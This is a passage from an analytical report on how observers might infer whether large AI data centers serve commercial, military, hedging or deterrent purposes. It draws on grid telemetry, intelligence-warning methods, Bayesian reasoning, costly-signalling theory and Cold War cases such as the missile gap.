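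Grid operators might learn something without a meter inside the fence. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose comparing the power readings that substations already send to grid control rooms every second. If several data centers share one training job, their demand should move together. The researchers summarize this in an index, which for N sites with equal variation and the same correlation r between every pair is

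index = (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N.

The method gives three unrelated sites a score of 0.33 and three that move in perfect step a score of 1. In tests on a simulated grid with three AI data centers, it distinguished synchronized periods from normal ones well. Readings taken once a second are too slow to capture the basic rhythm, so the method looks for shared episodes of 10 to 30 seconds. It could help show whether separate buildings are working as one machine, which photographs leave unclear. But the records belong to grid operators, so a government could probably obtain them for domestic sites, while a foreign observer usually could not.

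### From workload to purpose

Even if an inspector knew for certain that the hypothetical site was training a model, the power record would not show whether the model was for the owner's commercial or defence customers. The rhythm of the power draw depends on things like the size of the model, the number of chips and the links between them. A developer training a coding assistant and a ministry training a model to plan air strikes could produce the same power record. Both uses might even start from the same model, which the owner later fine-tunes for the ministry.

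Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that expose neither the model's values nor its training data, so that owners could accept monitoring without giving up secrets. This makes owners more likely to consent, but it also excludes most of the evidence about purpose. For example, a method that revealed whether a model had learned from radar data or customer emails would have to expose information that owners want to protect.

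Inference is at least as ambiguous, because running a model can be the military use itself. A ministry that uses a finished model to sort surveillance images isn't training anything, so an inspector looking for secret training would see the irregular demand typical of inference and clear the site. Kimpson's comparison with declared work might not help either. If the owner declares that a site serves a particular model and then replaces the customers with intelligence analysts, the chips' computations may barely change.

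Knowing the workload narrows the possible uses somewhat. A site in the middle of a long training run is not an idle reserve, although its owner may still be keeping later options open. An owner who declared only inference but is found training has misled the inspector, but companies also hide training from competitors, so the lie does not indicate that the owner is building a weapon.

A record kept over months would be more useful than a single test because it could show the owner switching workloads. If the invented site stopped serving customers and was running a training job at full power four days later, the inspector would know that this part of a conversion takes at most four days. That would be more reliable than an estimate based on notice periods and staffing, though the inspector would still have to find out who asked for the change.

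## Indicators of purpose and how warning analysts weigh them

An observer who wants to find out who asked for a change of workload has to look beyond the machines to contracts, job advertisements, budgets and official statements. Most of this evidence could have an innocent explanation, so the observer has to combine many weak signs into one judgement. Military intelligence services have done this since the early Cold War and call it indications and warning. They look for signs that a rival is preparing a hostile act and try to warn their government before it happens.

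### Grabo's method

Cynthia Grabo was an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialized in warning from 1949. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002) condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. In her method, analysts first establish a baseline by keeping files on how a country normally behaves and how it goes to war, including its alert procedures, mobilization laws and past exercises. They then list the steps the country must take, or probably would take, before an attack, such as moving ammunition forward. In Grabo's terms, each step on the list is an indicator, and a report that the country is taking that step is an indication.

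When something departs from the baseline, analysts enter it in a chronology under the date it happened, which may be months before anyone reported it. Events that looked unrelated when the reports arrived may turn out to have begun about the same time. Analysts then give their judgement while the evidence is still incomplete, because nobody can confirm a forecast of an attack until it is too late.

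American services began compiling these lists in about 1948, drawing on logic, the rival's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. For example, they refined their lists of Soviet indicators after watching the Soviet Union prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. But nobody has publicly documented a state turning a large commercial AI buildup to military use in a crisis, so a list of the steps involved has to rest on logic and doctrine alone.

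Grabo cautions that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on an indicator list, and that intelligence services see only a fraction of those. She also estimates that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an analyst who received no information could report a normal situation every day and usually be right. Similarly, someone who called every new data center commercial would have an excellent record but would miss any built for another purpose.

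She also argues that an extraordinary buildup of military force is often the best single evidence of intent, because states do not ordinarily pay for one without expecting to use it. This is harder to apply to compute, because a data center can earn back its cost. Her argument, like Jervis's point about railways that carry no trade, therefore applies mainly to spending on things no customer would pay for.

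Grabo's advice in *Strategic Warning* against waiting for better evidence is more useful. The last days before an attack may bring fewer new signs because the preparations are complete, even though many people expect the evidence to improve as an attack approaches. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May. Converting compute to military use could follow the same pattern. Disconnecting the customers might take only hours, so the visible steps would come months earlier, when the owner obtained security clearances for its staff or connected the site to a classified network.

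Officials who insist on certainty may not agree on what it would look like. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant. Each officer had a definition that the others disputed.

### Heuer's test of diagnostic value

Analysts may also settle on one explanation and collect evidence that fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits the alternatives. To counter this, Heuer (1999) proposes the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that began as articles for CIA analysts.

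The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method in which a group of people with different perspectives first lists the possible explanations, because individuals are poor at thinking of them all. The analyst then lists the significant evidence and draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst judges how well each item fits each hypothesis and sets aside items that fit all of them equally well. The favoured hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and names future events that would change it.

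Heuer's example of evidence with little diagnostic value is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The idea has a simple mathematical form. For two readings of a buildup, A and B,

diagnostic value = probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true.

A value of 1 means that the evidence does not help distinguish between the two readings, however striking it looks. The size of a data center often has a value close to 1, because a builder might want a large one for any of the purposes.

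### What to look for around a data center

The table applies Heuer's test to the main kinds of evidence about purpose. Its entries are deductions from how builders with each purpose would probably behave.

| Indicator | Reading it favours | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by, or a contract with, a military body | Planned military use | The ministry is one customer among many and buys ordinary office software |
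| A contract that reserves capacity for an emergency | Hedge toward military use | Routine planning for floods or cyberattacks |
| Location on a base, or heavy physical protection | Planned military use; a deterrent if the owner publicizes the protection | Cheap land and spare grid capacity; storms and insurers' demands |
| Connection to a military network | Planned military use | The work is payroll, health records or supply |
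| Military procurement notices | Planned military use | A small trial, or officials following a fashion |
| Recruitment of staff with security clearances | Planned military use, or a hedge toward it | One government contract unrelated to most of the site |
| Researchers suddenly stop publishing | Secret planned use | Competition, or fear of sanctions |
| Military doctrine and budgets | Any of the readings, depending on the wording | A ministry relabels old programs as AI |

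*Contracts and ownership.* In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They show that the American military wants to use frontier models, but they are too small to explain the buildup. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a single 100-megawatt data center at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month.

A contract dispute can reveal more than the contract itself. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use. The public learned a good deal about what each side wanted, but little about the purpose of any one site, because the dispute concerned models, which can run in many data centers.

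Ownership is even weaker evidence. The same month, the Pentagon posted a list of "Chinese military companies" that included Alibaba and Baidu, and soon withdrew it. Alibaba denies working for the Chinese military. Even if the listing were justified, an observer would still have to find out which of the companies' data centers did the military work, because both also serve enormous numbers of ordinary customers.

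*Siting and protection.* In the United States, a location on a military base is becoming a less reliable sign of military use. In October 2025, the US Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centers. The Department of Energy had already chosen four of its sites for private AI projects, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which have long histories of nuclear weapons work. Government land can offer space and access to power, and a private tenant may sell its compute to anyone. A foreign analyst with only satellite images could easily mistake such a site for a military one.

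Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in China's western deserts, many of them in Yiwu county in Xinjiang. American rules barred these types of chips from China. Yiwu belongs to Hami prefecture, which also contains the missile silos described earlier. This is weak evidence of a military purpose, because the prefecture is larger than Greece and has plenty of wind, sunshine and empty land. The Chinese government has also encouraged companies to build data centers in the west. Bunkers or air-defence batteries around the data centers would be much stronger evidence than their location.

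*Links to military networks.* In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for American government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Some of this will be in facilities that Amazon keeps separate for secret and top-secret data. Ordinary customers cannot use those facilities, so a connection to a classified network is highly diagnostic of government use. It doesn't show whether the user is an army planning operations or a civilian agency studying nuclear physics. Observers of China rarely get an announcement like this, and the appearance of a buried fiber-optic cable reveals little about who uses it.

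*Procurement notices.* Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Some of the military's first reported uses of DeepSeek's models were in its hospitals. Anyone can download the models, so a military unit could run one on its own servers without using DeepSeek's compute. The tenders are therefore good evidence of military interest in the models, but they reveal little about the purpose of DeepSeek's data centers.

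Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, have collected nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military for 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers were private firms without obvious state ownership. A collection this large helps establish a baseline for judging whether a new notice is unusual. The collection leaves out secret purchases, which are probably the ones that matter most.

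*Staffing.* In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. The appointments show a close relationship between the army and the industry, but the army said it wanted advice, which doesn't require a data center. A job advertisement that asks for top-secret clearance at a named site is a more useful indicator, though less newsworthy. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The aim could have been to protect either military or commercial secrets.

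*Silence in publications.* Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, made the best-known inference from silence. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

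Flerov was right, but the silence was weaker evidence of a bomb than the outcome suggests. American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, well before their government committed to building a bomb. The journals could have looked much the same in 1942 if the government had decided against the project. Soviet spies in Britain had supplied more direct evidence.

Silence is harder to interpret in AI because secrecy is commercially valuable. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. In 1942, hardly anyone had a commercial reason to hide fission research. Analysts could now infer much from a silence only if it were sudden and confined to work with little commercial use. For example, a group might stop publishing on radar data while its colleagues continued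 to publish on everything else.

*Doctrine and budgets.* The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to compute in a national emergency. This openly provides for possible military use, but it covers an industry and does not identify particular sites. Budgets don't identify sites either. For 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems a separate budget heading for the first time and requested $13.4 billion, though some of the apparent increase may have come from the new heading. China's military writings have discussed "intelligentized" warfare for years, but its published defence budget does not show what it spends on AI.

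### Combining indicators with Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a judgement. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reading and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that reading were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an observer finds a large site and knows nothing about its owner. The example divides planned use into commercial and military, and all its numbers are assumed. If a large site is equally likely under all four readings, its size doesn't change their probabilities, because every prior is multiplied by the same factor. The observer then learns of a military contract, and later that the owner is publicizing the site widely.

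| | Commercial use | Military use | Hedge | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of a military contract | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the contract | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood of wide publicity | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the publicity | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

For the contract, the products are 0.035, 0.060, 0.030 and 0.015, which add up to 0.14. Dividing 0.060 by 0.14 gives 0.43 for military use. The contract is 12 times as likely under military use as under commercial use, but commercial use was initially seven times as probable, so military use is now only moderately ahead. Publicity then makes commercial use the most probable again, because an owner who wants customers advertises and a defence ministry often prefers not to. The probability of a deterrent is now almost five times its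 prior but is still only about one in four.

The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the purpose of the site is given. Often they are not. Suppose that after finding the contract, the observer sees advertisements for staff with security clearances and gives them the same likelihoods as the contract. The probability of military use would jump from 43 to 75 percent. But a company with a military contract needs cleared staff for it, whatever the rest of the site is for. The correct calculation uses

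P(contract and advertisements) = P(contract) × P(advertisements, given the contract),

with each probability worked out separately for each reading. If the contract makes the advertisements 90 percent likely under all four readings, they add nothing and the figure stays at 43 percent. A procurement notice, a press release and three news stories about the same contract should likewise count as one indicator. The publicity figures need similar care, because the owner may be publicizing the site to celebrate the contract.

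A more serious problem is that the likelihoods are invented, and a plausible change to one of them removes the evidence's apparent effect on the choice between commercial and military use. A likelihood of 0.05 for a contract under commercial use means that only one commercial site in twenty has a military customer. That looks low after 2025, when four leading American developers received Pentagon contracts. If the figure is 0.20 instead, the probability of military use after the contract is 24 percent, not 43. After the publicity, the probabilities are 71 percent for commercial use and 10 percent for military use, almost exactly their starting values.

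*Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of Heuer's book, advises analysts to state their assumptions and check how far the conclusion depends on them. In this example, an honest observer would report a 10 to 22 percent probability of military use and explain that the range depends on how common military contracts are among commercial sites, which researchers could find out by counting. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which missing fact would help most.

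### Trials of the competing-hypotheses method

Heuer's matrix avoids invented percentages, but it can give odd results because it leaves out priors and the strength of the evidence in favour of each reading. Suppose an analyst rates the contract as inconsistent with commercial use and the publicity as inconsistent with military use, and finds nothing that counts against a hedge or a deterrent. The hedge and the deterrent then tie for first, because the matrix counts only the evidence against each reading. Yet their combined prior was only 20 percent, and the Bayesian calculation still ranks commercial use first.

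Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to receive a half-day of training in the method and told to use it. The others worked however they liked. Everyone received the same invented case about a captured man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer. The most likely tribe was the Conda, at 46 percent.

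| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnostic value | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Training made the analysts pay more attention to diagnostic value, as Heuer intended, but did not make them more accurate. Most of them ignored the population shares, which serve as the priors. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of relying on inconsistent evidence alone, so the trial tested the method as analysts use it, which differs from Heuer's design.

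For someone judging AI compute, ignoring priors would be the more dangerous mistake, because most large data centers probably serve ordinary customers.

The trial has limits. Its participants had about 14 months' experience on average and worked with exact percentages, which real cases don't provide. A sample of 50 could also miss a modest benefit. Earlier studies offer little support for the method either. One that Dhami and colleagues review had only 24 participants, and the method reduced bias among people without experience in analysis but not among experienced analysts. In another, all nine groups of students used the method, so there was no comparison group.

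Two simple corrections worked better. The analysts in the trial also gave a percentage for each of the four tribes, and these added up to an average of 177 percent in the trained group and 154 percent in the other. Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 100 percent removed about a third of the error. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. A group judging the purpose of a data center could do both with a spreadsheet. They could still use Heuer's list of hypotheses and his question about diagnostic value, but leave out the count of inconsistencies.

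### Egypt's mobilization in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 after preparing largely in the open. Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal and called up reservists, ostensibly for an exercise. Israeli intelligence saw much of this but still rated war unlikely until the final hours, and American intelligence made the same mistake.

A list of indicators would have included nearly everything Egypt did before the October 1973 war. The indicators were hard to interpret because a call-up of reservists was close to normal behaviour by then. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, later wrote that Egypt had called up and released reservists more than 20 times before the war. In May, Israel had responded to an earlier alarm with costly preparations, and no attack came.

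To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior probability of an attack in early October was 5 percent. If a call-up was certain before an attack but also 80 percent likely without one, its diagnostic value was only 1.25, and seeing one should have raised the probability of an attack to about 6 percent. If call-ups had only a 5 percent chance of happening in a normal fortnight, seeing one should have raised it to about 51 percent.

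Israel also had better evidence. On 4 October the Soviet Union began to evacuate the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria. Suppose an evacuation had a 50 percent chance of happening if an attack was coming and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The evacuation should then have raised the probability of war from 6 to 77 percent. But some analysts thought the Soviet Union might have quarrelled with its Arab partners, as it had in 1972 when Egypt expelled most of its advisers. If they put the chance of an evacuation without a coming attack at 10 percent instead of 1, the probability of war would have risen to only 25 percent.

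Bayes's rule would therefore have helped Israel only if its analysts had chosen good likelihoods, and their choices depended on what they already believed. They mainly believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. This had once been a reasonable reading of Egyptian thinking, but President Sadat had since decided on a limited war that did not require such weapons. Grabo lists preconceptions of this kind among the most serious obstacles to warning, and points out that the more people hold a belief, the more facts it takes to overturn it.

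The case applies directly to compute. If a government practised moving military work onto commercial chips every few months, observers would learn less from each exercise as the exercises became routine. They would need a sign that distinguished a real conversion from an exercise, such as customers losing access for longer than usual.

### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains the American surprise of 1941 as a failure to separate signals from noise. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and many reports pointed toward war. But many more pointed elsewhere or meant nothing, and it became obvious which ones mattered only after the attack. Compute buildups also generate a lot of noise, because developers announce sites they never build and politicians describe commercial projects in the language of national power.

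In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that such failures are inevitable. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and leaders often fail to act on the warnings they receive. Remedies also have drawbacks. An agency that lowers its threshold for raising an alarm will miss fewer attacks but issue more false alarms, and its readers will learn to ignore its warnings.

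Grabo blames analysts more than Betts does. She thinks most failures happen because analysts poorly examine the evidence they already have, and that a minority of analysts has often been right when the majority was wrong. But she also describes a reaction that Betts would expect after a failure. When the invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised American officials, many of them began to fear an invasion of Romania, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border.

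The two explanations call for different remedies. If poor analysis is the main problem, observers of compute should keep better chronologies and listen to dissenters. If Betts is right, governments should also prepare so that a missed warning does less damage. Egypt's case supports both, since Israel's analysts had much of the evidence, but Israel had no cheap way to respond to every Egyptian call-up.

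Counting warnings only as hits or misses can hide these differences. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for judging warnings on a scale from full success to complete failure. An analyst who correctly warned that a site was preparing for military work, but expected the change a year later than it came, would have been partly right, and a government could still have used the warning.

### Warning proposals for AI

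Proposals for warning about AI are at an early stage, and most concern dangerous capabilities more than the purpose of data centers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of the American policy research organization RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. One of the five problems is that advanced AI might give a country a decisive weapon quite suddenly. A government worried about that would want to know what a rival's largest sites were for, but Mitre's question is about preparing for the result.

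RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* also puts planning ahead of detection. It points out that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but still failed to plan for the worst cases. Betts would probably agree about the need to plan. But analysts who assumed the worst when interpreting evidence would classify almost every large data center as a military threat.

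SCSP and CETaS (2025), an American think tank and a British research center, examined whether current AI systems could help forecast geopolitical events. The two main challenges they list are scarce, inconsistent data and the difficulty of modelling individuals' decisions. Both would also hamper an AI system that tried to infer why a company or ministry had built a data center.

The American government's AI Action Plan comes closest to an official program. It directs intelligence agencies and other departments to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security, but it does not specify which signs to look for. The agencies may well have a list but would be unlikely to publish it. CSET's procurement data could supply part of a public list, as Epoch AI's database already does for capacity.

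No public list of indicators for compute appears to exist like those American services began in 1948, let alone one with tested likelihoods. Researchers could start one with sites whose later use is known, such as Colossus 1 and Meta's Prometheus. They would record what outsiders could see of each site at the time, then count how often a military contract or a secure hall preceded military use. They would also need to include ordinary commercial sites, because suspicious cases alone could not show how often the same signs are innocent. Proctor (2024), a review of the warning literature, treats warning and response as a single process, so a useful list would also have to name the official who should hear about each sign and what that official could do about it.

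## Signals, bluff and deliberate ambiguity

A list of indicators becomes less useful once builders know what is on it. A company that expects observers to look for military contracts can sign them through a subsidiary, and one that wants to look strong can announce a site it never builds. Observers therefore have to ask how easily a builder could have faked each piece of evidence.

### Signals and indices

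Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning depends on convention, such as a diplomatic note or a press release, and a liar can produce one as easily as an honest sender can. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to the facts. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes an index as too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is.

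A company's claim to run a gigawatt of chips is a signal, while the heat leaving its cooling towers is an index. The heat shows that the site is active but not what it is used for, as the Texas bitcoin mine demonstrated.

Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A builder that knows analysts count cooling towers could install extra towers for a small fraction of the price of the chips those towers would cool. Heat is harder to fake because the builder would have to pay for the electricity.

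### Sunk costs and tied hands

Later work focused on what a signal costs its sender. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs by taking a step they must pay for up front, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they don't follow through, such as making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking.

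In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so also makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledges that the absence of bluffing is puzzling, since real leaders sometimes bluff.

Real actions often both sink costs and tie hands, as Slantchev argues military moves do. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types by distinguishing when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on the sender's later actions. The table gives invented examples of all four for a data center whose owner promises to serve only commercial customers.

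| Type of cost | When the owner pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Money already spent on the halls |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | A 15-year electricity contract with no exit |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A penalty owed to customers if the owner gives their capacity to the military |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping the promise | Equipment that earns back its price only from commercial customers |

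In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Quek also points out that a government sinks the cost of a new military base when it builds the base, not when it announces it. The same is true of a data center, so an announcement is much weaker evidence than a construction site.

### Why an expensive site may reveal nothing

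Even a finished site may reveal nothing about its purpose. Suppose a site costs 5 units of money to build and is worth 10 to a builder who wants commercial customers and 8 to one who wants it for military work. Either builder would gain from building it, so an observer who sees the site learns only that its owner values it at more than 5.

The site's cost would distinguish the two builders only if it fell between what the site was worth to each. At a cost of 9, the commercial builder would go ahead and the military one would not, so an expensive site would be evidence of commercial intent. If the site were worth 12 to the military builder and cost 11, only the military builder would go ahead. Grabo's argument that an extraordinary buildup shows intent fits the second case.

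Now suppose that either builder can open the site to inspectors. The commercial builder would lose 1 by doing so, mostly through disruption. The military builder would lose 6, because it would have to move its secret work elsewhere. Either would gain 4 from being believed, perhaps because a foreign government would then relax its export controls.

| | Commercial builder | Military builder |
|---|---|---|
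| Value of the site | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of building | −5 | −5 |
| **Result if the site stays closed** | **5** | **3** |
| Cost of opening | −1 | −6 |
| Value of being believed | +4 | +4 |
| **Result if the site opens** | **8** | **1** |

The commercial builder gains 3 by opening and the military builder loses 2, so only the commercial builder opens. Observers can therefore believe that a builder who opens is commercial. This works as long as being believed is worth more than 1 and less than 6. If it were worth 7, for instance because a rival was threatening to bomb closed sites, the military builder would move its secret work elsewhere and open too.

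### Innocent builders with something to hide

The game's assumption that an innocent builder has little to hide is often untrue. A developer may have training methods that competitors would value, or customers who insist on confidentiality. If the harm from opening is 5 for such a company, its net loss from opening is 1, so it stays closed even though it does no military work.

Suppose that 90 of 100 builders are commercial and 10 are military, and that 30 of the commercial builders have valuable trade secrets. If those 30 and all 10 military builders refuse to open their sites, a refusal raises the probability of military use from 10 percent to only 25 percent. If no commercial builder had trade secrets to protect, a refusal would raise it to 100 percent.

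The secrets also give the other 60 commercial builders less reason to open their sites. When every closed site was military, opening spared a commercial builder from certain suspicion, a benefit worth 4. Now a closed site has only a 25 percent chance of being military. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, it falls to 1, which is barely enough to make opening worthwhile. An open site is still good evidence of innocence, but some of the 60 may now keep theirs closed, in which case a refusal to open may reveal very little.

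Less intrusive inspections would help reveal intended use if they reduced the burden on companies with trade secrets more than the burden on military builders. A power meter exposes no customer data, but a ministry that only runs finished models could accept one as easily as a company could.

### When builders reveal and when they hide

A builder that wants to deter a rival has the opposite problem, because the rival must know about something the builder might prefer to keep secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine will destroy all life if anyone attacks. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told the world about it.

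Green and Long point out that some capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make the submarines quieter, which is what happened after a spy ring eventually revealed it. A state could claim to have such a capability, but a rival would have little reason to believe it without proof, and the proof might show the rival how to defeat the capability.

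One suggestion is that, before revealing a capability, a state should ask whether it has anything else that could do the same job and how easily the rival could respond. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications. By contrast, the United States reportedly concealed a program for disrupting Soviet command systems because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, similarly conclude that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability that they could replace and that the rival may be unable to counter.

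A state can also reveal only part of a capability, and Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145* that it can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. During the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure can push a rival into spending on defences against something it only partly understands.

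A hall of chips, like a tank, works just as well after a rival has photographed it, so a builder loses little by showing its size. Revealing how the chips are used can destroy the advantage they provide. If a ministry's model had found a flaw in a rival's air defence software, for example, revealing the flaw would let the rival repair it. A builder could therefore show the world a gigawatt of chips and still struggle to prove that they gave it a military advantage. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues more broadly that opacity and the incentive for secrecy make military AI especially hard to brandish.

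Revealing a site also gives away its location, which matters if a rival might attack it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

A deterrent works only if the rival knows about it, so secrecy toward the rival counts against the deterrent reading. Public silence is weaker evidence, because a government can brief a rival privately without outside researchers seeing it. The owner may also be planning to reveal a secret site later, which could quickly turn it into a deterrent. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, states might reveal a secret capability in a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

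### The missile gap

The best-documented bluff about a military buildup is the Soviet Union's exaggeration of its missile production, which followed a real achievement. In August 1957 the country tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organized the "mass production" of ICBMs. A paper by CIA analysts that June accepted the claim as fact, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of studies.

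American estimates of the Soviet force fell steeply over the next few years. Most of the figures below come from three sources: the collection; CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that the agency's analysts prepared in 1968; and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of the estimate that corrected the error.

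| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| Later in 1960 | By mid-1961, about 200 according to the Air Force, about 50 according to the Army and Navy |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time; the Air Force dissented with about 50 |

According to the CIA review, even the last figure was somewhat high. A 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department, put total deployment of the first-generation missile at four launchers in one complex. The United States probably had the larger force from as early as 1959.

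The Soviet tests were an index of a working missile, but analysts, who had almost no information about production or deployment, also treated them as evidence of how many missiles there would be. Sherman Kent, who directed the drafting of the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that his office would have preferred not to give numbers. It gave them because the weapon was so important and defence planners were pressing for figures. Analysts also assumed that because the Soviet Union could deploy the missile quickly, it would. The 1961 estimate concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had instead chosen to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. A company that can afford a million chips might similarly skip the current generation and wait for a better one.

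The armed services disagreed even though the agencies shared the same raw evidence. Bird and Bird note that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own and was the service most likely to benefit from a large threat. This fits Yarhi-Milo's argument that organizational interests and individual biases influence which indicators observers find credible. British analysts, working from much the same information, were more accurate about Soviet ICBMs. But they did poorly on shorter-range missiles for most of the period, so their assumptions were better suited to estimating ICBMs.

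Sources also disagree about what caused the scare. The CIA review argues that the estimates contributed to it, but that the cause was the shock of Soviet successes and public comparisons with American plans. The CIA helped write the estimates, so it had some reason to play down their role. Bird and Bird give Soviet deception a larger role, though they also describe Americans who had their own reasons to believe in the gap, including politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower.

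Photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, and reports from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, settled in 1961 whether the Soviet Union had a large missile force. Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of every possible launch site could have proved it did not, but that standard is stricter than necessary. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of just over half the likely areas and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. A force of 200 launchers in groups of eight would have filled 25 complexes, and coverage of a random half of them would have shown five or fewer only about once in 500 cases. The evidence could not rule out another two or three complexes, but it made a force of hundreds of launchers very unlikely.

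Public databases cover roughly half the world's AI compute capacity. That should be enough to notice if a country were building dozens of giant sites, but not to rule out one or two, particularly if the owner has chosen places where observers rarely look.

Khrushchev's bluff worked for more than two years, but it also hurt the Soviet Union. Soviet successes prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs, and the boasts made it harder for anyone in Washington to argue for restraint. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was far ahead. The case does not contradict Fearon's model, which covers costly signals, because Khrushchev's claim of mass production was not a costly signal.

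### Iraq's aluminium tubes

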